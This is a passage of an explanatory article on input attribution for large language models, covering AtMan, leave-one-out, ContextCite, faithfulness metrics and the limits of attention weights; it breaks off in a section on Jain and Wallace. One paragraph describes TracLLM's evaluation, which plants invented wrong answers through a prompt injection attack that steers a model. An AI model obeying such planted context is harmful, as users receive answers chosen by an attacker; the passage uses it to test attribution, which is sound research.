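# Input attribution for large generative models: AtMan and related methods

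## What does it mean to attribute an output to its input?

Input attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, such as a word of a prompt or a patch of a photograph, a number for how much it influenced that output. Many of the older methods come from work on classifiers, which choose one label from a short list. Generative models write an answer of any length, piece by piece, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of pieces, so applying the older methods to them takes some care. AtMan, short for "attention manipulation", is an attribution method for generative models. The company Aleph Alpha published it in 2023 with the Technical University of Darmstadt and several other research bodies.

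*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the continuation "fries". Nearly everyone would pick "burgers" as the word that mattered most, and AtMan also gives it the highest score. But a person who picks that word is drawing on knowledge of English and fast food, while the model computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations and may or may not arrive at "fries" the same way. Asking which word most influenced the model's output therefore requires some knowledge of that arithmetic.

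### From a prompt to the next token

Language models work on tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or, in models that accept pictures, the vector that represents one patch of an image. Nearly all current language models are versions of the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The paper's English-German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens.

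Given the tokens so far, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. The model then draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

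Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers take logarithms, which makes the log-probability of an answer the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. When there is one known target, cross-entropy, which training reduces, is the negative of the log-probability. It is 0 for a token the model was certain of and grows as the token becomes less likely. In the burgers example, "Fries" starts with a cross-entropy of 1.72, which is a probability of about 18% if the logarithms are natural.

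Between the prompt and the logits lies a stack of layers. Each token enters the first layer as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and each layer revises the vectors at all positions. Part of every layer is an attention block, which contains a number of attention heads working in parallel (the original transformer had eight). One head works as follows:

1. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position.
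2. To revise a given position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position and divides by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. The results are the attention scores.
3. A causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so that a position can draw only on itself and on what came before.
4. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which sum to one for each query.
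5. The head adds up the values, each multiplied by its attention weight.

If we stack the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices Q, K and V, the whole step (leaving out the mask) is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d to help training, because they suspected that long vectors would give large dot products, which push the softmax into a range where its gradients are tiny.

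Attention taken from one token in this step always goes to the others, which matters for any method that interferes with the step. Suppose three positions have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the first score from 2 to 0 changes the weights to about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The second and third weights more than double, although their scores stay the same.

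Layers also contain a feed-forward block, a small network that revises each vector further. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the feed-forward block processes each position independently, while the attention heads take in the current position and all earlier ones. The model computes the next token from the vector at the last position, so whatever "burgers" contributes to "fries" has to pass through attention at some point. Both kinds of block have skip connections, which add the block's result to the vector it received instead of replacing that vector. The final vector is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and everything the blocks have added.

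There are at least two reasons to be cautious about reading attention weights as the explanation. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "burgers" already contains information from "Ben", "likes" and "eat", so attention to that position is no longer attention to that word alone. Also, a large attention weight has little effect when the value vector it multiplies is close to zero. Huang and Chan (2026) warn in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that an attention weight does not necessarily reflect a token's contribution to the output.

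### One score for each part

An attribution can be defined as a function that takes a model, an input and a target, which is the piece of output to explain, and returns one attribution score for each part of the input. Deiseroth and colleagues define an "explanator" with these three arguments, although formally it returns a yes-or-no label for each part, while the scores that AtMan computes are real numbers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add a fourth argument, a baseline input for comparison. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that some methods give signed scores, which separate tokens that pushed a prediction up from tokens that pushed it down, and others do not. A method that reports only the length of a gradient vector, for instance, does not distinguish a word that made "fries" more likely from one that made it less likely.

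The definition is deliberately open about what counts as the target, how large the parts are, and what to compare the input with. Each of these choices can change which words rank highest.

An example from Yin and Neubig's *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) shows how the choice of target can change the scores even when the prompt, model and predicted word stay the same. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". When the scores explain why it predicted "barking" rather than "crying", they point to "dog". When they explain why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking", they point to "stop", since one stops a dog from doing something unwelcome. These contrastive scores explain the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. Because of the softmax, that difference equals the logarithm of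 the ratio between the two probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues give a reason for preferring the contrast, which is that many tokens of similar meaning compete for probability in a large vocabulary, and a score for one token alone mixes up grammar, meaning and whatever else made it likely.

The target can also be longer than a token. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) lets the user select any unbroken stretch of a response, such as a sentence, and measures its probability given the prompt and the preceding part of the response. This means that once an answer has named a town, a later sentence that repeats the name may depend very little on the prompt directly, because the model can copy the name from its own earlier text.

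Attribution also requires choosing how large the parts of the input should be. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call each part a source, which may be a word, a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document, but they mostly use sentences. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, also use sentences, arguing that a token on its own is ambiguous and that a sentence is the smallest unit that expresses a complete thought. This argument has some merit, but a sentence that contains both a name and a date gets a single score, which doesn't show which of the two the model used.

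Adding up the scores of individual words does not always show how much a sentence matters. Suppose a ten-word sentence carries a fact that the model's output depends on. If we delete any single word, the model may be able to infer it from the other nine, so each word gets a low score. Deleting the whole sentence removes the fact and can change the output a great deal.

The least visible of the three choices is what to compare the input with. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the need for a comparison to how people ordinarily assign blame: when we hold something responsible, we imagine what would have happened without it. A network has no built-in way to represent a missing input, so someone has to choose a stand-in. They suggest a black picture for an image and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each token's vector. Another option is to ablate, or remove or replace, part of the prompt.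 Ablating each part alone and recording the change in the target's probability is called leave-one-out. AtMan instead leaves every token in place and suppresses one at a time, meaning it weakens the attention paid to that token.

These comparisons measure different things. Deleting "burgers" leaves the garbled text "Ben likes to eat and". If "fries" then becomes less likely, the cause might be the missing word, or it might be that the model was rarely trained on text this garbled. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same concern about images, where altering a picture may lower a network's score simply because the training data contained nothing like the altered picture.

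Even when two methods agree on all three choices, they can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, moves both numbers in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the slopes. The first number is the smaller one throughout, so it gets all the credit. A rival method from the economics of cost-sharing switches the numbers on one after the other, in both possible orders, and averages the results. Whichever number comes second produces the whole rise, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective", although their paper sets out to derive the right method from axioms. Their point applies even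 more to a language model, where thousands of tokens interact.

### What caused the output and what supports it

Outside this line of research, "attribution" often means giving a source for a claim. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, proposed separate terms for the two meanings. Corroborative attribution identifies text that supports an output, while contributive attribution identifies what caused it. They applied the second term to training data, asking how the model would have behaved if its developers had trained it without a certain document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the distinction to the prompt, asking how the model would have behaved if a certain source had been missing from its context. Below, "contributive attribution" has this prompt-based sense.

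A search for supporting text and a contributive method can return different results when a model misreads a true sentence. Suppose a company report in the prompt states that sales fell from 40 million to 30 million, and the model writes that sales rose. The search may well return nothing, since nothing in the report supports the claim. A contributive method, if it works, returns the sentence about falling sales, because the model would not have written about those figures without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this kind of case to argue for contributive scores, because someone who wants to find and fix the error needs the sentence the model misread.

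Conversely, a model may answer from what it learned in training while an article in the prompt happens to contain the same fact. The article then supports the answer without having produced it, and a contributive method should give it a score near zero. Worledge and colleagues note that corroboration does not depend on the model. In their running example, the question is the Moon's diameter and the answer is "3,475 kilometers". A source that supports this answer does so whichever model wrote it. Readers therefore can't infer from a good citation that the model used the cited text, or from a high attribution score that the claim is true.

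### Faithfulness and plausibility

A contributive score can still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Attribution scores are therefore faithful if the high-scoring parts are the ones that influenced the model, and plausible if they are the ones a person would have marked as the relevant evidence. High scores on "burgers" are plausible whatever the model did, but they are unfaithful if it would have written "fries" after any sentence about eating that ends in "and".

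Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that helps its users without faithfully explaining the model. It colours the words of a text by their supposed importance, highlighting random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system will do better at their task, because sensible-looking highlighting accompanies correct answers. But the highlighting is designed to reveal nothing about how the model works, so helping users is not a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human judgement as a test, arguing that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need it explained.

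How much harm an unfaithful explanation can do depends on the setting. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, worse than an obviously useless one.

They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may be higher for some models, tasks or inputs than for others, rather than requiring perfection. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find one. They also note that explanations that colour the words of an input assume that its parts contribute independently of each other, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse. It fails even for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, because the effect of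 changing one number depends on the other.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers who study hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, also use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between a model's output and the user's input. In that sense, a summary can be faithful to an article even when an explanation of the summary is unfaithful to the model.

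### What access each method needs

Attribution methods fall into a few families. The simplest uses attention weights as scores. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the target's logit or probability is to a small change in each token's vector. Relevance propagation passes the output value back through the network layer by layer, using rules to divide it among the inputs. Ablation methods change the prompt and record the effect on the target. AtMan uses attention manipulation, which records the effect of changing the attention scores inside the model instead.

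Someone who has the model's weights can use any of these methods, but most of the strongest commercial models are available only through an interface that accepts text and returns text, sometimes with probabilities. Rezaee and colleagues sort attribution methods by the level of access each one requires. Methods based on attention weights or gradients require access to the inside of the model, which Rezaee and colleagues call white-box access. Leave-one-out requires only the probability of the target under each altered prompt, which they call gray-box access. AtMan does not fit neatly into this scheme. It computes no gradients and needs only forward runs of the model, but it alters the attention scores during those runs, which an outside customer cannot do.

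Asking a model which parts of the prompt it relied on requires only text, but Rezaee and colleagues do not count this as attribution, because the model's reply justifies the output without isolating the inputs that influenced it, and the reply may be a plausible invention. They instead train a separate network on prompts and responses collected from the model, so that it learns which prompt sentences go with which response sentences. A second network then selects the prompt sentences for a given part of an answer and, once trained, does so without further queries to the model. Such a stand-in for the large model is called a surrogate model, though the term more narrowly means a simple model fitted to imitate how the large one responds to ablations. Rezaee and colleagues describe their framework as observational and not causal, so its scores can suggest where a contributive link might lie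 but do not measure one.

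## How can an attribution be tested for faithfulness?

A model's internal computation does not come with one correct list of influences against which to check attribution scores. For this reason, Rezaee and colleagues call the evaluation of attributions for open-ended text ill-posed. Human annotations can't replace such a list, because overlap with them measures only plausibility. Deiseroth and colleagues used this overlap as part of their test of AtMan.

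Most tests treat the scores as predictions about what happens when part of the prompt is removed. Removing a high-scoring sentence should change the output more than removing a low-scoring one, and anyone who can run the model can check this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage over citations that a model writes itself, which are hard to validate.

### Deleting or keeping the top tokens

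Two widely used tests are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits to DeYoung and colleagues, who codified them in 2020. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) writes both as differences between probabilities. For a prompt x, a target y and the set r of highest-scoring tokens:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency gap = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

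Suppose the model gives the target a probability of 0.80. Deleting the two tokens that the attribution method ranks highest lowers the probability to 0.20, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. Keeping only those two tokens gives a probability of 0.70, so the sufficiency gap is 0.10. A faithful method should have high comprehensiveness and a small sufficiency gap, so this method does well on both.

The two tests can give different results. If the prompt states a fact twice and the method identifies one copy, that copy may be enough to produce the output, but deleting it changes little. If the output depends on two facts and the method identifies only one, deleting that fact changes the output a lot, but keeping it alone is not enough to produce the output.

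Papers differ in how they report these quantities. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports the probabilities that remain, which it calls "disruption" and "recovery". In the example these would be 0.20 and 0.70, and a low disruption is good. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts only whether the model's prediction changes. If the model in the example is choosing between two answers, deleting the top tokens changes its prediction, but the gap of 0.10 is not counted because 0.70 is still a majority.

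### How many tokens to delete

Deleting exactly two tokens is arbitrary. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) averages comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of tokens. A deletion curve covers the whole range. The researcher deletes the highest-scoring tokens, then the next highest, and so on, and plots the target's probability at each step. The faster the probability falls, the better the method. An insertion curve starts from an empty prompt and adds the highest-scoring tokens first.

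These curves are hard to interpret without a curve for random scores, because some targets hardly depend on any particular token. Jantsch and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, on short factual statements and on film reviews. With random scores, disruption and recovery were 14.2 and 22.8 on the factual statements. On the reviews they were 84.4 and 85.9, presumably because the reviewer's verdict is clear from many places in a long review. A disruption of 80 is therefore only slightly better than chance on the reviews, but would be far worse than chance on the factual statements.

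A steep curve can also mean that the model breaks down whatever one deletes. To allow for this, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, draw a second curve, deleting the lowest-scoring tokens first, and measure the area between the two. Over n steps, the average distance between the curves is

(1/n) Σₖ [p(y after k steps, least relevant first) − p(y after k steps, most relevant first)]

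where other measures of the model's confidence can take the place of p. Damage that any deletion would cause lowers both curves and so largely cancels out. Random scores should come out near zero, and a negative result means that the low-scoring tokens mattered more than the high-scoring ones. This does happen. When Achtibat and colleagues tested next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, random scores got −0.07 and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, got −3.49.

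### Whole answers and all the scores

Differences between probabilities work badly for long answers. If an answer has 50 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.80, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.000014, and no deletion can lower it by more than that. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use logarithms. For a response R, a context C and a question Q:

top-k log-probability drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k sources, Q)

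A fall from 0.80 to 0.20 gives a drop of 1.39 in natural logarithms, and so does a fall from 0.0008 to 0.0002.

The top-k drop takes no account of how a method scored the remaining sources. The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues devised for training data and Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted to prompts, uses all the scores. The researcher ablates random subsets of the sources and, for each ablation, adds up the scores of the sources that remain. That sum is the predicted effect. The linear datamodeling score is Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted effects and the probabilities that the model actually gives the original response:

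LDS = ρ( {f(v₁), …, f(vₘ)}, {τ·v₁, …, τ·vₘ} )

Here τ is the list of attribution scores, vᵢ is a list of ones and zeros showing which sources ablation i keeps, and f(vᵢ) is the resulting probability of the response.

Suppose three sources, A, B and C, have scores of 5, 3 and 1. The scores sum to 8 for A and B, 6 for A and C, 5 for A alone, and 4 for B and C. If the actual probabilities with only those sources kept are 0.70, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.10 respectively, the predicted order is right except that "A and C" and "A alone" are swapped, so the rank correlation is 0.8.

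Only the order of the scores matters here, so a method can do well even if their sizes are quite wrong. Infidelity, one of the measures in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), does depend on size. It is the average squared difference, over many perturbations, between the change the scores predict and the actual change, so 0 is a perfect result.

### Damaged prompts and what replaces the missing text

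All of these tests run the model on damaged prompts, so a change in the output may be due to the garbled text, as in the burgers example. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removal tests are unsuitable for large language models. Unnatural text may trigger behaviour such as a refusal, and a model may answer from memory rather than from the prompt, in which case removing the evidence does not change the output.

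One way to address the problem of unnatural text is to restrict which tests count as valid. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the altered inputs. For example, replacing a token with a mask is valid if the model saw masked contexts in training. This solves the problem for models trained on such inputs, but it doesn't help with models trained only on ordinary text.

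Researchers can also ablate the prompt in ways that disrupt the text less. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly remove whole sentences, which tends to leave readable text. Jantsch and colleagues, in their tests on reading comprehension and film reviews, ablate tokens only within the supporting paragraph or the review, because an incomplete sentence just before the target distorts the result.

Memory poses a different problem, which Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) examine in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. In one of their examples, a page of software documentation correctly supports the model's answer, but the model may already know the answer, so removing the page has little effect and the page gets a low score. Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, although it is the right result under the contributive definition. They want a score for the knowledge that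 a passage carries, which should stay high even if the model has learned the same thing elsewhere. This is mostly a disagreement about what to measure, but their objection matters in practice. A low score alone doesn't show whether a passage was irrelevant or redundant, so a system that discards low-scoring passages may throw away the evidence for its answer.

Results also depend on what replaces the removed text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens and mention a placeholder as an alternative, while Jantsch and colleagues replace the token vectors with zeros. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, many implementations substitute a baseline token to keep the length stable. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the choice matters and propose the area between the two curves as a remedy. This works as long as the replacement does similar damage in both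 removal orders, which is not guaranteed. Repeating the test with a second replacement would show whether the ranking of methods depends on the replacement used.

### Methods that resemble their own test

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that leave-one-out is an oracle for the top-k log-probability drop when k is 1. Both measure the same fall in log-probability, so no other method can score higher. This is no longer guaranteed when k is 2 or more, because leave-one-out can miss both sentences when two repeat the same fact.

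Trinh and colleagues extend the complaint to the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well attribution scores predict the effects of random ablations. ContextCite, the surrogate method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fits its scores to such ablations. Trinh and colleagues compared four methods on three models and three datasets, and ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score in all nine cases. AttriBoT, a fast approximation to leave-one-out, had the largest top-1 drop in six. In the three cases with Llama 3 8B, its drop was smaller than ContextCite's, although no method could have beaten exact leave-one-out. Similarly, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods that guarantee completeness, the property that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, trivially pass a test for it.

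If influence is defined as the effect of removing one source, then leave-one-out measures influence, and its top-1 result is correct. But that result follows from the definition, so it is not independent evidence that the method works.

As an alternative, Trinh and colleagues test whether the model still answers correctly. They take the accuracy gained from the top k passages alone and the accuracy lost without those passages, and divide each by the accuracy gained from the full context. Their main score is the geometric mean of the two ratios. With the top three passages on Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, the TracLLM method scored 0.66 and ContextCite 0.38, although ContextCite had the higher linear datamodeling score on all three other datasets.

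This changes the measured outcome but still involves removing text, so the problems of damaged prompts and memory remain. Some of the figures also look unreliable. For three of the four methods, every such ratio on Llama 3 8B is a multiple of one eighth after rounding, which suggests that the context changed the answers to very few questions.

### When larger scores get better results

Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which Zhao and Shan introduced in 2024, are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that avoid a sharp cut between kept and deleted tokens. Both use each token's attribution score, which must lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. If a token has a score of 0.7, Soft-NS keeps its vector with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise replaces it with zeros, while Soft-NC keeps the vector with a probability of 0.3.

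The effect on the output is the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token distributions, P for the original prompt and P′ for the masked one:

H(P, P′) = (1/√2) · √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)² )

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Writing Δ(keep) for the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, Δ(remove) for the distance when they tend to go, and Δ(0) for the distance when every vector is zero:

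Soft-NS = max(0, Δ(0) − Δ(keep)) / Δ(0)

Soft-NC = Δ(remove) / Δ(0)

Huang and Chan found a flaw in this design. The expected number of words kept in the Soft-NS test equals the sum of the scores. A method whose scores are larger on average therefore keeps more of the prompt, and may do better for that reason alone. The same method removes more of the prompt in the Soft-NC test.

Their correction, Pi-Soft-NC and Pi-Soft-NS, gives every method the same expected number of kept words. They choose a target share π and raise all of a method's scores to a power α, which they find numerically, so that the average becomes π:

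(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both rank the tokens in the same order, but the averages are 0.50 and 0.36. For π = 0.5, the first method needs α = 1, which changes nothing, and the second needs α = 0.5, which takes square roots and produces exactly the first method's scores. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, averaging over 15 random maskings each time, and report the area under the resulting curve.

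The correction changes the rankings considerably. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on IMDb film reviews. Value zeroing zeroes one token's representation at a time, and Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own gradient method.

| Scores from | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Pi-Soft-NS (area) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
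| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random numbers fall from second place to last, while attention weights rise from seventh to first and value zeroing rises from last to second. The bias is harder to see in the original Soft-NC figures, where random numbers got 0.005, about the same as most other methods.

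Across five datasets, no method clearly wins on Pi-Soft-NS. Grad-ELLM has the best average on Pi-Soft-NC for both Llama and Mistral 7B, but this is weak evidence that it is more faithful. On Llama its lead comes from one dataset, BoolQ, where the values go above 2 because partly masked prompts shifted the output further than a prompt of zeros did. On the other four datasets it averages 0.55, behind value zeroing and attention weights at 0.57. On Mistral it averages 0.520, against 0.499 for random numbers. Huang and Chan also tuned Grad-ELLM's number of layers for each dataset and model on these same measures, but ran most of the rival methods with default settings.

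Holding the attention weights fixed changes the ranking of the methods again. In the main test, the model recomputes its attention for each masked prompt. In a variant, Huang and Chan reuse the attention weights from the original prompt, so masking a token changes only the content it supplies. With the weights fixed, Grad-ELLM drops from first to seventh of nine on Pi-Soft-NC on Llama but stays first on Mistral.

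Most attribution methods beat random numbers only when π is above about 0.5, which means keeping or removing more than half the prompt. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the model needs a lot of context or because the methods rank the top tokens wrongly. On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, random numbers have a better average Pi-Soft-NC than integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and input × gradient. Huang and Chan also concede that prompts with zeroed vectors may differ from natural text even when the amount of text is equalised.

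*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* equalises the amount of perturbation more simply, by perturbing the same number of distinct tokens for every method and setting the random baseline to the average of that number.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of check in 2018, based on the idea that an explanation of a model should change when the model does. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) describes the "cascading" form of the test, which resets the layers to their initial values one after another, starting at the top. After each reset, the researcher recomputes the attribution and measures its rank correlation with the original. In the paper's test on ResNet-18, an image classifier, the correlation for the paper's own method fell significantly as more layers were reset, as it should. A companion check trains a copy of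 the model on randomly shuffled labels and compares its explanations with those of the original model.

If a method gives the same scores for a trained network and a scrambled one, that is strong evidence that it is unfaithful. A method that always highlights capitalised words would fail in this way. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because random numbers computed from the model's weights would also change when the weights did.

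Ding and Koehn's consistency tests check whether scores stay the same when they should. According to *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), one test compares the scores for a model with those for a smaller model trained to mimic it, and another swaps tokens in the input without changing the model's decision. A difference between the two models' scores seems to me weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and faithful scores should then differ.

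### Planting the evidence

Researchers can come closer to knowing the correct attribution by planting the cause of an answer themselves. *TracLLM* (2025) has a chatbot invent a wrong answer to a question, then uses that answer in a prompt injection attack, which plants text in the context to steer the model. If the model then gives that wrong answer, the planted text is almost certainly responsible, and a good method should rank it first. However, the test is fairly easy because the answer has one conspicuous cause. A method could pass it and still do badly when an answer draws a little from each of several passages.

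Grammar supplies another kind of key. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, built a benchmark of 29,000 samples of real text in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They explain the difference between the two logits and count a success if the verb's subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens. The best method depends on the model:

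| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP (relevance propagation) | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| ALTI-Logit (decomposition of the logit) | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Random numbers | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

Gradient size ties for first place on BERT, a 2018 model, but is barely better than chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the model families differ so much, and it would be unwise to assume that a ranking from one family holds for another.

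A grammatical answer key can be wrong. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark had used the first subject in each sentence, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. With the right subjects, ALTI-Logit's score for GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81 on a measure based on the rank of the correct token. Even with a correct key, a model may pick a plural verb because of a nearby plural noun that isn't its subject, and a faithful method would then lose marks for pointing to that noun. Arras and colleagues use only samples that the model gets right, but the model may still have relied on the wrong word, so they suggest synthetic tasks to control for this.

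*AttributionLab* (2023) tested attribution methods in artificial settings where the relevant inputs are known by design. The methods still disagreed with one another, so the lack of a known correct answer can't explain all of their disagreements on real models.

For language models, the newer benchmarks control what the model knows. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on one set of cybersecurity texts and held out another. They then built 1,987 questions, each with three passages from either set, and adapted four attribution methods to label which passages the model had learned. The best result was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. The methods' rankings of the passages also changed after fine-tuning, with overlap between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. However, the benchmark's answer key records which set a passage came from, not whether the passage influenced the model's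 answer. The near-chance result therefore shows that the scores can't separate memory from context, but it doesn't show whether they correctly measure the effect of removing a passage.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tunes models on fictitious facts to avoid overlap with what they already know. Its benchmark concerns training documents instead of prompts, but two of its findings are relevant to the tests above. Redundant copies of a fact and distracting documents consistently made attribution worse. The evidence within a document was also concentrated in a few tokens, so averaging scores over the whole document diluted it. Several methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the correct documents when they added up only the top token scores.

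## Can attention weights be read as an explanation?

Attention weights require the least extra computation of any attribution scores, because the model computes them anyway. They also have a clear meaning, since each one is the factor by which a head multiplies a value vector. Information moves between positions only through attention, so an earlier token that gets almost no weight anywhere can hardly have influenced the next token. The weights show where each position could have got information.

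Some attention heads look very informative, but the weights themselves don't indicate which heads to trust. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, a report of an American football match and asked for a kicker's shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and added that his three field goals were of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gives high weights to those three numbers in the report, but two other heads give high weights to words that seem unrelated to the answer.

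### What the weights leave out

Attention weights leave out both the size of the value vectors and the effect of the feed-forward blocks, which can amplify or discard a head's output without changing that layer's attention weights.

Attention weights are also the same whichever target is being explained, unlike the contrastive scores for "barking", because the model computes them before it produces any logits. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". The model probably attends to words relevant to both, although it writes only one.

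Average attention weights may stay almost unchanged even when a model's behaviour differs greatly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a certain word, which models sometimes disobey. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strongest, the word's mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model disobeyed and 1.2% when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These figures are averages over heads, so the weights in a few heads may still have differed between the two cases.

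The most obvious problem is that some tokens collect attention without carrying relevant content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named them attention sinks. It measured attention from the last position of 4,096-token texts and found that the first token often received more than half of it in all but the two lowest layers. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, so this attention adds little to the weighted sum of value vectors.

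A likely reason for sinks is that a head's attention weights have to sum to one, even when no token is useful to it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that the sink keeps the vectors at different positions from mixing too much. Many models are trained with a special marker at the start of every text, and they lose the sink if the marker is missing. Models trained without the marker still develop a slightly weaker sink on whatever token comes first.

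Researchers still disagree about whether sinks carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that a sink encodes global information that shapes the output. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that in a causal model, attention never updates the first token's vector from other tokens. A sink at that position therefore can't encode information about the rest of the prompt. It still matters to the computation, because removing it takes away a large part of the softmax's denominator, which raises all the other weights and badly damages the model's performance. Leave-one-out may therefore also give the sink a high score, for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

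### The dispute between Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) makes the best-known argument about attention as explanation, but it predates most of this work and mainly studies LSTMs, a different kind of network that reads a text word by word and updates a running memory. The LSTMs in the study read in both directions, and a single attention layer on top combined the vectors for all the words into one vector for the final prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, detecting diabetes in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

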